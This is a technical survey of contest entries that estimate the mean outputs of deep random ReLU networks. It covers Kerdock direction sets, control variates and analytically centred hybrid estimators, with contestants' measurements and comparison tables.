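skibidi toilet's measurements support the overall gain. On 30 networks with six orientations each, the variance per forward pass was 0.0420 for independent normal inputs, 0.0290 for random opposite pairs of fixed length, and 0.0185 for the complete set. The complete set is therefore 2.27 times as efficient as plain sampling and 1.57 times as efficient as random pairs.

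Randomly rotating the whole set makes the estimate unbiased, just as a random shift does for a lattice. Searching for a good rotation doesn't help. skibidi toilet selected an orientation on a fixed group of 50 networks and gained 17.7%, no more than selection noise would produce. When ely2sh ranked rotations on one half of the networks, the ranking did not hold on the other half.

### Why mutually unbiased bases work

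ely2sh proved that mutually unbiased bases are the best choice among sets made of whole bases. The result concerns infinitely wide ReLU networks with random weights, and the quantity it minimises is the squared error averaged over those networks. The set must also contain every direction's opposite and give all directions equal weight.

As in the earlier calculation of the variance at each Hermite degree, the similarity of two inputs at one layer is a fixed function $T$ of their similarity at the layer before. Applying $T$ once per layer to the inner product $\rho$ of two directions gives the similarity $K(\rho)$ of their outputs. For $N$ directions and their opposites, the average squared error is proportional to

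$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} J(\langle u_i, u_j\rangle) - q, \qquad J(\rho) = \frac{K(\rho) + K(-\rho)}{2},$$

where $q$ doesn't depend on the set. A good set therefore makes the average of $J$ as small as possible.

The power series of $T$ has no negative coefficients, so $J$ is a convex function of $\rho^2$. For any two orthonormal bases, the squared inner products $\rho^2$ between one direction in the first basis and all 256 directions in the second add up to 1, so they average $1/256$. Because $J$ is convex and this average is fixed, the average of $J$ is lowest when every $\rho^2$ equals $1/256$, which is the definition of mutually unbiased bases. This holds at every depth.

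The advantage of Kerdock bases shrinks as networks get deeper. The theory predicts that random bases have 2.42 times the MSE of Kerdock bases with one hidden layer, 1.67 times with eight and 1.19 times with 32. At 32 layers and width 256, ely2sh measured a ratio of 1.29, somewhat larger than this infinite-width prediction. The theory also ranked the sets correctly.

There is a simple way to see what the bases do. Let $a$ be the MSE from one basis, and let $-d$ be the average covariance between the errors of two mutually unbiased bases. With $B$ bases,

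$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{a}{B} - \frac{B-1}{B}\,d.$$

For independent random bases, $d$ is zero. ely2sh's two measurements at $B = 128$ imply $a = 4.35 \times 10^{-5}$ and $d = 7.6 \times 10^{-8}$. The covariance between any two bases is tiny, but it removes more than a fifth of the error when there are 128 bases.

This also explains why using only part of the set worsens the contest score. The error falls faster than $1/B$, so the sample count no longer cancels from the score. The formula predicts that 97 bases have 1.43 times the MSE of all 129, and skibidi toilet measured $1.438 \pm 0.026$. If the MSE scaled as $1/B$, the ratio would be only 1.33. skye_nygaard found a steeper decline, with contest scores 37% worse at 96 bases and 56% worse at 32, though that test used weights stored at low precision.

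The complete set is too large for the budget in the contest's second phase. At width 1,024 it would have 1,050,624 directions, about 16 times the number of plain samples the budget allows. With only a small fraction of the bases, the advantage over random bases should be much smaller.

### Is the last basis worth 19% or 1%?

ely2sh's contest entry used 128 bases and left out the coordinate axes. ely2sh had at first taken this set for a 5-design and thought that its exactness explained the good results. In fact its average of $u_1^4$ is only a third of the true value. Yet adding the missing basis improved the MSE by just 0.9%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.5%, and 0.8% more directions would account for nearly all of that. The theory had predicted 0.9%. A random network has no preferred axes, so an error confined to the neighbourhood of the coordinate axes hardly affects it.

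Team Puffi's comparison gives 19% for the same basis. jamesrahenry pointed out the conflict, which remains unresolved. The other, smaller figure has much better support because it comes from four times as many networks and from 16 orientations, whereas Team Puffi reused networks from its development work and describes the comparison as exploratory.

Adding one basis to 128 others is also unlikely to produce a 19% gain. If Team Puffi ran both sets in the same orientation, the new basis's error would need a correlation of about −0.9 with the error of the rest, but the covariance $d$ above implies a correlation of about −0.02. So the two runs probably differed in something else, such as orientation. Luck with orientation could also explain why Team Puffi got a ratio of 1.02 for randomly signed bases, while ely2sh got 1.29.

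### No fixed set does much better

The contestant Kellen Heraty proved a broader result, which jamesrahenry reports. No fixed set of up to 66,048 directions, with any nonnegative weights, has an average squared error more than 0.0233% below that of the complete Kerdock set, whether or not the directions form bases. Like ely2sh's theorem, this result is about the average over infinitely wide random networks, here with 32 layers. It doesn't cover negative weights or directions chosen after looking at the network.

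The proof uses a polynomial of degree 5 that never exceeds the similarity function $K$ and touches it at three points. If no weight is negative, replacing $K$ with the polynomial for pairs of different directions cannot increase the calculated error. Because a 5-design is optimal for the polynomial, this replacement gives a lower bound on the error of every set. The Kerdock set comes very close to the bound because its directions, apart from opposite pairs, have only three possible inner products, 0 and $\pm1/16$.

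skibidi toilet gives a simpler argument for degree 6, the first at which the set isn't exact. Add up the sixth powers of the inner products between all pairs of directions. Each direction contributes at least 2, from its products with itself and its opposite, so any set of this size made of opposite pairs has a total of at least 132,096. The Kerdock total is 132,354, only 0.195% higher. A set that was exact at degree 6 would need at least 2,861,952 directions, 43 times as many.

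### Scores in the contest

The leaderboard scores reflect both the benefit of the directions and reductions in compute. The table also includes two entries not yet discussed. *Public #16 → #40 despite a better score* describes another complete Kerdock entry, and *My Approach Write-Up for the submission 327651* describes a related set based on BCH, a different error-correcting code.

| Entry | Directions | MSE | Score |
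|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo, run by the grader | about 64,850 random inputs | $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| skye_nygaard | 66,048 | $2.42 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| *Public #16 → #40* | 66,048 | $2.43 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.44 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Submission 327651 (BCH) | 112,000 | $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.23 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| ely2sh | 65,536 | $2.30 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.08 \times 10^{-7}$ |
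| Team Puffi | 66,048 | $1.89 \times 10^{-7}$ | $0.91 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| skibidi toilet | 66,048 | $2.05 \times 10^{-7}$ | $0.86 \times 10^{-7}$ |

skye_nygaard's score is 4.2 times better than plain sampling. A factor of 2.7 comes from the lower MSE and 1.6 from using less of the budget. For skibidi toilet the factors are 3.2 and 2.4, helped by exact corrections in the first two layers and by skipping neurons that rarely fire. Team Puffi's MSE also benefits from a control variate. The BCH entry has the lowest MSE because it uses many more directions, and its error per direction is no better than that of the Kerdock entries.

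The public networks seem to have been easier than average. On 100 new networks, skibidi toilet's MSE rose to $2.60 \times 10^{-7}$ and the expected score to $1.07 \times 10^{-7}$.

### The error at high degrees

A 5-design can't help with the part of the output at degree 6 and above. trim_qewas estimated that Hermite degrees of 7 or more account for 10–16% of the variance at 32 layers. On that estimate, even a method that is exact for all lower degrees would improve on plain sampling by only a factor of 7 to 9.

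The Kerdock results suggest that the high-degree share is larger. At degree 6 and above, the set does about as well as random opposite pairs, so its remaining error shows how much variance those degrees carry. The figures from skibidi toilet imply that even degrees of 6 or more carry about 22% of the variance of a plain sample. Heraty attributes 14% of the remaining error to degree 6, which leaves about 19% of the variance at even degrees of 8 or more, excluding any at odd degrees.

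The high degrees come from the kinks in the ReLU. When trim_qewas replaced it with a smooth function of similar shape, the high-degree variance fell by a factor of 3 to 7, although the network was still strongly nonlinear. The kinks are too numerous to treat one by one. Each of the 8,192 neurons switches on across its own surface in the input space, and 99.1% of random inputs lie within 0.001 of at least one such surface. (A typical input has length 16.)

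### Weights chosen for each network

Heraty's theorem does not rule out adapting the weights to the network, and doing so could in principle reduce the error a great deal. In an experiment from andrei_bulzan's *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, which jamesrahenry summarises, each of the 129 bases provides its own estimate of the final means. The usual estimator weights these estimates equally, but weights fitted to the true answer for each network removed 95.6% of the error.

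With 129 adjustable weights and 256 output neurons, some of that is overfitting, so andrei_bulzan also fitted the weights on some of the output neurons and tested them on the others. The error was still about 5.5 times lower than with equal weights. The errors of a deep network's output neurons mostly move together, so the true means of some neurons give a lot of information about the errors of the rest. A real estimator couldn't fit weights this way, because it doesn't have any of the true means.

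andrei_bulzan then tried to choose the weights using an analytic estimate in place of the truth. The resulting change in the weights was almost unrelated to the ideal one, with a cosine of 0.018 between them, and it removed only 1.1% of the error.

Team Puffi had the same difficulty when choosing a subset of the bases. The first 38 Kerdock bases had an MSE of $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ on 40 networks. Using the true answer to choose 38 bases for each network lowered this to $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$, well below the error of the complete set. Without the answer, Team Puffi chose bases whose average matched a reference on quantities that an estimator can compute, such as the mean activations of early layers. This improved the match but didn't reliably lower the final MSE, because later layers can rotate the error or recreate it. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* estimates that a working selection rule could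 reduce compute to 10–20% of the budget.

One entry may have found such a rule. The contestant ednacob led after the final rescore of Phase 1 with an MSE of $3.63 \times 10^{-8}$. That is 5.2 times lower than the best complete Kerdock entry, an improvement close to the gain in andrei_bulzan's test on held-out neurons. jamesrahenry takes this as a sign that ednacob's estimator adapts to each network, but had no published description of the method to check that against.

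## Control variates with an exactly known mean

The methods so far choose the inputs carefully and average the network's outputs without correcting them. A control variate provides a correction. It is a second function $h$ of the same input that is correlated with the network's output $f$ and has a known mean. If the sample average of $h$ is above its mean, the sample average of $f$ is probably off too, and subtracting a multiple of the excess in $h$ from the average of $f$ removes part of the error.

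### The best coefficient

The estimator is

$$\hat{\mu}_\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^N \Big[f(X^{(r)}) - \beta\big(h(X^{(r)}) - \mathbb{E}[h]\big)\Big].$$

The subtracted term has mean zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed coefficient $\beta$. With independent samples, its variance per sample is

$$V(\beta) = \mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,h) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h),$$

which is a parabola in $\beta$. At its lowest point,

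$$\beta^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}, \qquad V(\beta^*) = (1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(f),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $f$ and $h$. The gain over plain sampling is therefore $1/(1-\rho^2)$. A correlation of 0.5 gains a factor of only 1.33, while 0.9 gains 5.3 and 0.99 gains 50. An inaccurate $\beta$ wastes some of this but introduces no bias. At $2\beta^*$ the control gains nothing, and beyond that it does harm. An inaccurate value for $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is a more serious problem because it biases the estimate.

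With several controls, $h$ and $\beta$ become vectors. If $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the controls and $c$ is the vector of their covariances with $f$, then

$$\beta^* = \Sigma_h^{-1}c, \qquad V(\beta^*) = \mathrm{Var}(f) - c^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}c = (1-R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Fitting the linear regression $f \approx a + \beta^\top(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$ to the samples by ordinary least squares gives the coefficients $\beta$, and the intercept $a$ is the estimate of the mean. $R^2$ is the share of the output's variance that the controls explain. If the controls are uncorrelated with each other, $R^2$ is the sum of their individual shares.

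For a single ReLU neuron with a standard normal pre-activation $z$, two controls reduce the variance from 0.341 to about 0.011. The first control, $z$, has mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of $1/2$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so $\beta^* = 1/2$. Subtracting $z/2$ leaves $|z|/2$, which has variance 0.091. The second control, $z^2 - 1$, has mean 0, variance 2 and a covariance of 0.399 with the neuron, so its best coefficient is 0.199, and it removes another $0.399^2/2 = 0.080$ of the variance. With 1,000 samples, using both controls reduces the typical error from 0.018 to 0.0034. The controls are the Hermite polynomials of degrees 1 and 2, so they remove exactly the variance at those degrees.

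### Fitting the coefficients

In practice the covariances are unknown, so we usually estimate $\beta$ from the same samples. The fitted $\hat\beta$ then depends on the sampling errors it is used to correct, which introduces a bias of order $1/N$. For the neuron with control $z$, the estimated mean output is too low by about $0.399/N$. At 1,000 samples this bias is 0.0004, compared with a typical random error of 0.0095, so the squared bias is less than 0.2% of the variance.

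Cross-fitting avoids this bias when the samples are independent. It splits them into groups and corrects each group with coefficients fitted on the others.

Fitting many coefficients also adds noise. If the outputs and controls are jointly normal, fitting $k$ coefficients to $N$ samples multiplies the remaining variance by

$$\frac{N-2}{N-k-2}.$$

With 65,000 samples and the 256 inputs as controls, estimating the coefficients increases the variance by only 0.4%. Adding all the degree-2 Hermite polynomials brings the number of controls to 33,152 and multiplies the variance by 2.04, though the normal formula is only a rough guide for polynomial controls. In WhestBench's 32-layer networks, degrees 1 and 2 carry about 43% of the variance. Removing them would leave 57%, but the noise in the coefficients would raise this to about 117%, which is worse than using no controls. Solving the regression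 would also take about 45 times the contest's compute budget.

Whitened pairs give the same benefit without fitting any coefficients. Their sample averages of degree-1 and degree-2 polynomials equal the exact expectations, so the correction $\hat\beta(\bar{h} - \mathbb{E}[h])$ from such controls is zero for any $\hat\beta$.

A control must also repay its compute. If a forward pass costs $c_f$ and evaluating the control adds $c_h$, the product of variance and cost improves only when

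$$(1-R^2)(c_f + c_h) < c_f, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad R^2 > \frac{c_h}{c_f + c_h}.$$

So a control that accounts for 5% of the total compute has to explain more than 5% of the variance.

### Why polynomials explain so little of a deep network

The best coefficient for an input $x_i$ is the network's average slope in that direction, because $\mathbb{E}[X_i f(X)] = \mathbb{E}[\partial f/\partial x_i]$ for standard normal inputs. A single ReLU neuron has only two slopes, and their average describes it fairly well. A deep ReLU network is also piecewise linear but has an enormous number of pieces. When trim_qewas ran 4,096 random inputs through a contest network, each landed in a different piece. A linear control captures the average slope over all the pieces, but not how the slope varies between them.

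At 32 layers, the best linear control should therefore gain a factor of only about 1.3, the same as any other method of removing degree 1. The best quadratic control should gain a factor of about 1.7.

Cubic terms would help much more. trim_qewas estimates that exactness through degree 3 would gain a factor of 3.4, which means that polynomials up to degree 3 account for about 70% of the variance. But 256 inputs give 2,829,056 terms of degree 3, about 43 times the number of samples the budget allows. The explained variance is spread over too many small terms to estimate all their coefficients.

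Ridge functions, such as first-layer neurons, are a more flexible choice. A ridge function has the form $g(w \cdot x)$, so it varies in only one direction and its mean is a one-dimensional integral. trim_qewas concluded that ridge functions are the only kind whose integrals can be computed exactly in 256 dimensions, and that adding one-dimensional functions gains at most a factor of 1.89, no more than polynomials do.

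Neither conclusion holds in general. Polynomials such as $x_1x_2$ have exactly known means but are not ridge functions, and sums of enough ridge functions can approximate any continuous function. The measured limit of 1.89 is therefore better read as a limit for sums of a practical size.

### Learned controls

Computer graphics researchers have developed methods that learn control variates from samples. Rendering an image means computing an integral for each pixel, such as the total light arriving from all directions. A neural network can learn to approximate the integrand, but it is useful as a control variate only if its own integral is available.

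Müller, Rousselle and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Control Variates*, avoid this difficulty by separating the control's shape from its size:

$$g(x) = G\,\bar{g}(x), \qquad \int \bar{g}(x)\,dx = 1.$$

The shape $\bar{g}$ is a normalising flow, a chain of invertible transformations that reshapes a uniform density. Each transformation has a formula for how much it stretches space, which keeps the density's integral at exactly 1. A separate neural network supplies $G$, the control's integral, and another supplies the coefficient. The integral of $g$ is then $G$ by construction, even when $g$ matches the true function poorly. A learned sampler places more samples where the two functions differ most. For light that has already bounced several times, Müller and colleagues skip the correction and accept a bias too small to see.

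Automatic integration, a method from 2021, trains a network to represent an antiderivative and uses the network's derivative as the control variate. With $d$ inputs, this requires differentiating the network $d$ times. The repeated differentiation also rules out ReLU, because its second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

Meister and Harada (2025), in *Geometric Integration for Neural Control Variates*, integrate a small ReLU network directly, using its piecewise-linear structure. Their method works on a square with two inputs:

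1. Each first-layer neuron switches on across a straight line. Draw all these lines, which cut the square into polygons.
2. Within a polygon, every first-layer activation is a linear function plus a constant, so each second-layer neuron also switches on across a straight line. Use those lines to cut the polygon again, and repeat for each later layer.
3. Split the final polygons into triangles. The network is linear on each triangle, so its integral there is the area times the average of its values at the three corners.

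The networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With two inputs, the first layer's 32 lines divide the input plane into at most 529 polygons, so this layer is easy to handle.

In a test that measured the shadowing in a detailed street scene, the control reduced the samples per pixel needed for an MSE of about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ from 32,768 to 19,456, including those used for training. But the total time rose from 136 to 155 seconds, because training, evaluating and integrating the network took 77 seconds. The control removed a substantial part of the variance, but not enough to make up for the time it added. It also reduced the error for direct lighting but not for indirect lighting, where the training data were too noisy.

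The geometric method doesn't carry over directly because it depends on having only two inputs. With 256 inputs, 32 first-layer neurons can divide the space into $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, regions. Even a single region would be hard to integrate over, because its boundary consists of many hyperplanes in 256 dimensions. Meister and Harada describe both their method and automatic integration as limited to low dimensions.

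Normalising flows work in high dimensions, so for them the main obstacle is compute. In rendering, one learned control serves a whole image, with a million pixels in Meister and Harada's main experiments, and each sample requires tracing light through a scene. In the contest, each network needs its own control, and a sample is only a forward pass through 32 small layers. A flow contains several neural networks, so evaluating it could easily take as much compute as evaluating the original network. The contest also requires much higher accuracy. Good samplers there have an MSE of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, some 200 times lower than in the rendering test.

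Another family of learned controls has no difficulty with the integral in any dimension. For standard normal inputs and any well-behaved function $\phi$ with vector values, Stein's identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_i}(X) - X\cdot\phi(X)\right] = 0.$$

The expression in brackets is therefore a control with mean zero, and $\phi$ can be a neural network. A constant $\phi$ gives the linear controls, and $\phi(x) = x$ gives $n - \|x\|^2$. Müller and colleagues object that such a control doesn't provide an approximate integral that can be used on its own, and that it changes whenever the sampling distribution does. Neither objection matters much for a network with a fixed input distribution. The remaining task is to find a $\phi$ whose control resembles the output closely enough to justify the compute needed for training and evaluation, including 256 partial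 derivatives per input.

A surrogate can make an estimate worse if its mean isn't known exactly. trim_qewas fitted a wide linear model to a network's outputs by least squares, then added a nonlinearity. The nonlinearity raised the model's bias from $10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Least squares with a constant term forces the errors to average to zero over the training sample, so the model reproduces the sample mean. Training by stochastic gradient descent doesn't guarantee this. The same surrogate would be harmless as a control variate, since the samples correct its errors, but only if its mean were known exactly.

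### What exact controls gain at 32 layers

The natural control for a deep network keeps the first layer and replaces every later ReLU with a multiplication by its average slope, which is the probability that the neuron is active. The result is linear in the first-layer activations:

$$h(x) = A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(1)}x), \qquad A = D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots D^{(2)}W^{(2)},$$

where $D^{(\ell)}$ is a diagonal matrix of those probabilities. Each first-layer activation has an exact mean of $0.399\,\sigma$, so $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is exact even if the probabilities are only approximate. The control also costs almost nothing. Because it is linear in the activations, the estimator needs only their sample average, and applying $A$ to that once takes about as much compute as one forward pass.

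Controls of this general kind have gained little in the contest:

| Control | Sampler | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, cross-fitted | independent inputs | 1.42 | *A calibrated account* |
| The same | Sobol points | 1.04 | *A calibrated account* |
| Linearised network or first-layer activations | lattice | 1.0–1.2 | *Unbiased randomized-QMC* |
| Exact first-layer means | Monte Carlo | 1.24 | trim_qewas |
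| First-layer activations | amalgonim's sampler | 0.93 | jamesrahenry |

*A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results* gives the most informative comparison because it tests one control on two samplers. The control removed 30% of the variance on independent inputs but only 4% on Sobol points. The 30% is slightly more than the 24.5% that amalgonim estimated for degree 1. The entry's Sobol sampler alone had a gain of 1.91, so adding the control would bring the total to about 1.99, compared with the 2.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

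*Unbiased randomized-QMC + Rao-Blackwell for post-ReLU activation means* gives the same explanation for its lattice. Evenly spread points and exact controls both remove the smooth, simple part of the output's variation, so they are substitutes. More accurate slopes for the linearised network made no difference either. The post concludes that a shifted lattice with an exact first layer is about the most efficient unbiased method in practice, but the randomly rotated Kerdock set, also unbiased, has since proved more efficient.

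jamesrahenry attributes amalgonim's loss to the weak correlation between first-layer activations and the output. That can't be the whole explanation, because a control with its best coefficient never increases the variance, however weak the correlation. The rest must come from the coefficients or the compute. Fitting 256 useless coefficients to 3,089 antithetic pairs, the number in amalgonim's main comparison, would raise the variance by 9%, which is enough to produce a loss of this size. Shifting the first-layer activations to their exact means uses the same information without fitting any coefficients, and it gained amalgonim a factor of 1.055.

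amalgonim treats the factor of 1.11 from a perfect first-layer correction as the limit for all controls with exact means, on the grounds that the only surrogate with a mean that can be written down is one whose later layers are linear. It applies to a sampler that had already removed most of the variance at degrees 1 and 2, though. On independent inputs the limit must be higher, since the linear control gained 1.42.

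The contestant who ran the four-point test of the $1/N$ law also tested the broadest set of controls. These included the third and fourth moments of activations, how often neurons were active, and the lengths of the inputs, each compared with its expected value. The contestant also tried the eight most important directions of the remaining error. Together these controls explained 0.49% of the variance, and under cross-validation the fit did worse than using no control. The contestant estimated that matching the top of the leaderboard would have required explaining about 40%. This sampler, too, had already corrected the first layer exactly, so the result is weak evidence of how the same controls would perform with independent inputs.

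### Controls on mirrored and Kerdock points

Antithetic pairing makes many controls useless, because averaging over a pair keeps only the even part of a function. An odd control, such as any linear one, averages to exactly zero over every pair and has mean zero, so its correction is always zero. A useful control must therefore have an even part. First-layer activations have one, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ averages to $|z|/2$ over a pair.

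Whitening the pairs weakens even that control. It fixes the sample average of $z^2$, which removes the degree-2 part of $|z|/2$ and reduces its variance from 0.091 to 0.011, so about seven eighths of the variation the control could have used is gone. Among polynomials, only those with even terms of degree 4 or more can still reduce the variance.

According to Heraty's theorem, as jamesrahenry reports it, polynomial controls of degree 5 or less in the input do not change the estimate from the complete Kerdock set of 66,048 directions. The theorem assumes that all inputs have the same fixed length and that the control's mean is taken over the sphere of that radius. The set is a spherical 5-design in every orientation, so $\bar{h} - \mathbb{E}[h] = 0$ and the correction is exactly zero for every rotation and every $\beta$. With 128 bases instead of 129, the same argument works only up to degree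 3.

The Kerdock set matches degree 4 with 66,048 points. amalgonim compared the number of conditions at each degree with the number of free coordinates in the points, and concluded that at least 718,229 points would be needed. That count assumes the conditions are independent, but the symmetry of the Kerdock set satisfies many of them at once.

Degree 6 is the lowest degree at which a polynomial control could help. It accounts for 14% of the remaining error, so removing all of it would reduce that error by a factor of only 1.16. There are about 400 billion degree-6 terms in 256 inputs, and Heraty tested a dictionary of 128 degree-6 controls. Even with coefficients chosen using the true answers, these controls explained only 0.235% of the variance, and they added 4.05% to the compute. Using them would have increased the product of variance and compute by 3.8%.

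Some exceptions to the theorem are not useful. For example, the control $\|x\|^2$ has mean 256 over normal inputs, but every point in the set has a squared length of 255.5, so the difference is always −0.5. Subtracting a multiple of this constant changes the estimate without reducing its variance, so it can only add bias. The theorem also doesn't apply when the directions have unequal weights, because the weighted set is generally no longer a 5-design.

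That limitation also does not apply to controls built from the activations of later layers, since these are not polynomials in the input. Such controls can correlate much more strongly with the output than anything computed from the first layer, but their exact means are unknown.

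## Control variates centred by an analytic approximation

Every forward pass already computes the activations at a middle layer, and an analytic estimator can approximate their unknown means. Centring a control variate on these approximate means gives a hybrid estimator, in which the samples provide the estimate and the analytic calculation removes part of the sampling error.

For example, suppose the analytic calculation puts a middle-layer neuron's mean activation at 0.80, but its average over the sampled inputs is 0.81. Suppose also that, across inputs, the output rises by 0.5 on average for each unit increase in this activation. The sample's average output is then probably about 0.005 too high, so the estimator subtracts 0.005. But if the analytic value is wrong and the true mean is 0.81, this correction introduces an error.

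### The algorithm

With a control at layer $k$ of an $L$-layer network:

1. Run $N$ inputs through the network, and keep their activations at layers $k$ and $L$.
2. Average them to get the sampled means $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ and $\bar{h}^{(L)}$.
3. Use an analytic estimator, such as cumulant propagation, to compute an approximate mean $a$ for layer $k$ from the weights.
4. Regress the final activations on the layer-$k$ activations across the samples. This gives a matrix $B$ that predicts how a deviation at layer $k$ shows up in the output.
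5. Return
$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{h}^{(L)} - \gamma\,B^\top\big(\bar{h}^{(k)} - a\big),$$
where the strength $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

Step 4 usually uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty keeps the regression from fitting noise when there are 256 controls and a few thousand samples. In hyojun_kwon's WhestBench entry, described in *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation*, the regression and correction took 5.6% of the compute. Fitting $B$ on half of the samples roughly halved this compute and raised the MSE by only 0.9%.

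Computing $B$ is also avoidable, because the estimator only needs the product $B^\top(\bar{h}^{(k)} - a)$. Team Puffi get this product by solving one linear system instead of one per output neuron. Liston, in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, skips the regression and carries the difference $\bar{h}^{(k)} - a$ forward through the network's actual weights, multiplying at each ReLU by the fraction of samples on which that neuron was active.

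### How the centre's error reaches the output

Let $\varepsilon = \bar{h}^{(k)} - \mu^{(k)}$ be the sampling error at layer $k$, $e$ the sampling error at the output, and $\delta = a - \mu^{(k)}$ the error of the centre. The difference in step 5 is then $\varepsilon - \delta$, and the estimator's error is

$$\hat{\mu} - \mu = \underbrace{e - \gamma B^\top\varepsilon}_{\text{remaining sampling error}} + \underbrace{\gamma B^\top\delta}_{\text{error of the centre, carried to the output}}.$$

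The first part averages to zero over repeated samples, and the second is the same every time. If we treat $B$ as fixed, the two don't interact in the MSE. With $\gamma = 1$ and $n$ output neurons,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (1-R^2)\frac{V}{N} + b^2, \qquad b^2 = \frac{\|B^\top\delta\|^2}{n},$$

where $V$ is the output variance per sample and $R^2$ is the share of it that the control explains. The control saves $R^2V/N$ and adds $b^2$, so it helps only while

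$$N < \frac{R^2V}{b^2}.$$

A smaller $\gamma$ reduces both the saving and the damage. The MSE is lowest at

$$\gamma^* = \frac{R^2V/N}{R^2V/N + b^2},$$

a special case of a formula that Liston derives for any way of carrying the difference forward. At this strength the control never does harm, but its benefit fades as $N$ grows.

The table shows this for values close to those of hyojun_kwon's layer-6 control. The output variance is 0.0405 per sample, and a perfect centre would reduce it by a factor of 2.4, so $R^2 = 0.58$. I use $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for $b^2$ because hyojun_kwon found that a perfect centre would lower the entry's MSE of about $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ by 11%.

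| Samples | MSE without the control | MSE with $\gamma = 1$ | Gain with $\gamma = 1$ | Best $\gamma$ | Gain at the best $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | $6.75 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.11 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.17 | 0.93 | 2.18 |
| 20,000 | $2.03 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.14 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.77 | 0.80 | 1.87 |
| 65,000 | $6.23 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.60 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.11 | 0.55 | 1.47 |
| 200,000 | $2.03 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.84 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.20 |

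At full strength, the centre's error cancels the whole gain at about 79,000 samples, even though the carried error behind it is only about 0.0005 per neuron. Nobody knows $b^2$ for a new network, so entrants choose $\gamma$ on development networks. The three entries described below use 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6.

### Choosing the layer

A later control layer explains more of the output's sampling error because fewer ReLUs separate it from the output, but the error of an analytic centre accumulates with depth. hyojun_kwon measured this trade-off at 32 layers. A control at layer 1 has an exact centre but gains a factor of only about 1.2. A control at the penultimate layer would gain a factor of about 110 with a perfect centre, since just one ReLU remains and most final neurons are far enough from zero that it is nearly linear. But with the analytic centre, this control was worse than plain Monte Carlo.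 The best control layers were roughly 5 to 8.

Liston separated the two effects by running each control with two centres on 30 networks. One centre came from the analytic calculation, and the other was almost exact, computed from far more samples than an entry could use. The MSE without a control was $1.928 \times 10^{-6}$.

| Control layer | MSE with the analytic centre | MSE with the nearly exact centre |
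|---|---|---|
| 13 | $1.785 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.565 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 18 | $1.845 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.359 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 24 | $1.896 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.056 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The MSE reduction grew from 19% at layer 13 to 45% at layer 24 with the nearly exact centre, but shrank from 7% to 2% with the analytic centre. The later layers therefore contain useful information, which the estimator can't use because the analytic centre is inaccurate.

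These gains are smaller than hyojun_kwon's, probably because whitening and pairing had already removed from Liston's samples much of the error that an early or middle layer predicts best.

A modestly more accurate centre would improve the estimator considerably. hyojun_kwon moved the analytic centre part of the way towards the true mean and repeated the search for the best layer. With 20% of the centre's error removed, the control at layer 12 beat the existing control at layer 8. Halving the error at every layer moved the best control from layers 10–12 to layers 16–20 and lowered the final MSE by 41–44%.

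That experiment shrank the error without changing its direction, but direction also matters because the error affects the estimator only through $B^\top\delta$. Even a large error does little harm if its direction makes $B^\top\delta$ small. hyojun_kwon trained a different analytic propagator on a large public dataset of exact moments, and the error of its centre at layer 6 was 23% smaller. *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier*, hyojun_kwon's summary of the work, reports that this centre still carried 11% more error to the output. The test used only eight networks, and the carried error fell on five of them but tripled on one. Training a centre to minimise its average error at the control layer therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

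Products of activations could serve as additional controls. In hyojun_kwon's tests, they would gain a further factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at deep layers if their exact means were known. But these means are second moments of the activations, which the analytic calculation approximates less accurately than first moments. With the approximate centres, the quadratic control did worse than the linear one at every layer.

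### Three contest entries

hyojun_kwon's entry puts the control at layer 6. It runs 6,000 Latin hypercube samples and computes the centre by carrying means, covariances and third cumulants forward, with a small correction at each layer that hyojun_kwon fitted in advance on other networks. The control reduced the variance by a factor of 2.39. To get this figure, hyojun_kwon fitted $B$ on half of the samples and applied the correction to the other half, so it isn't the result of overfitting to the sample. It also isn't a test on new networks. The entry clips each correction at 2.5 standard errors of the sampled mean, as insurance against a network with a very bad centre, but the clip never took effect in testing.

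Perfecting the centre at layer 6 would gain only 11%. Moving the control to layer 8 raised the MSE by 1.9%, and moving it to layer 10 raised it by 5.7%. hyojun_kwon also tried choosing the layer for each network separately, using the gap between the sampled mean and the centre as a warning sign. This lowered the MSE by 4% on the networks used to tune the rule, but raised it by about 10% on 20 new ones and made no difference on another 30.

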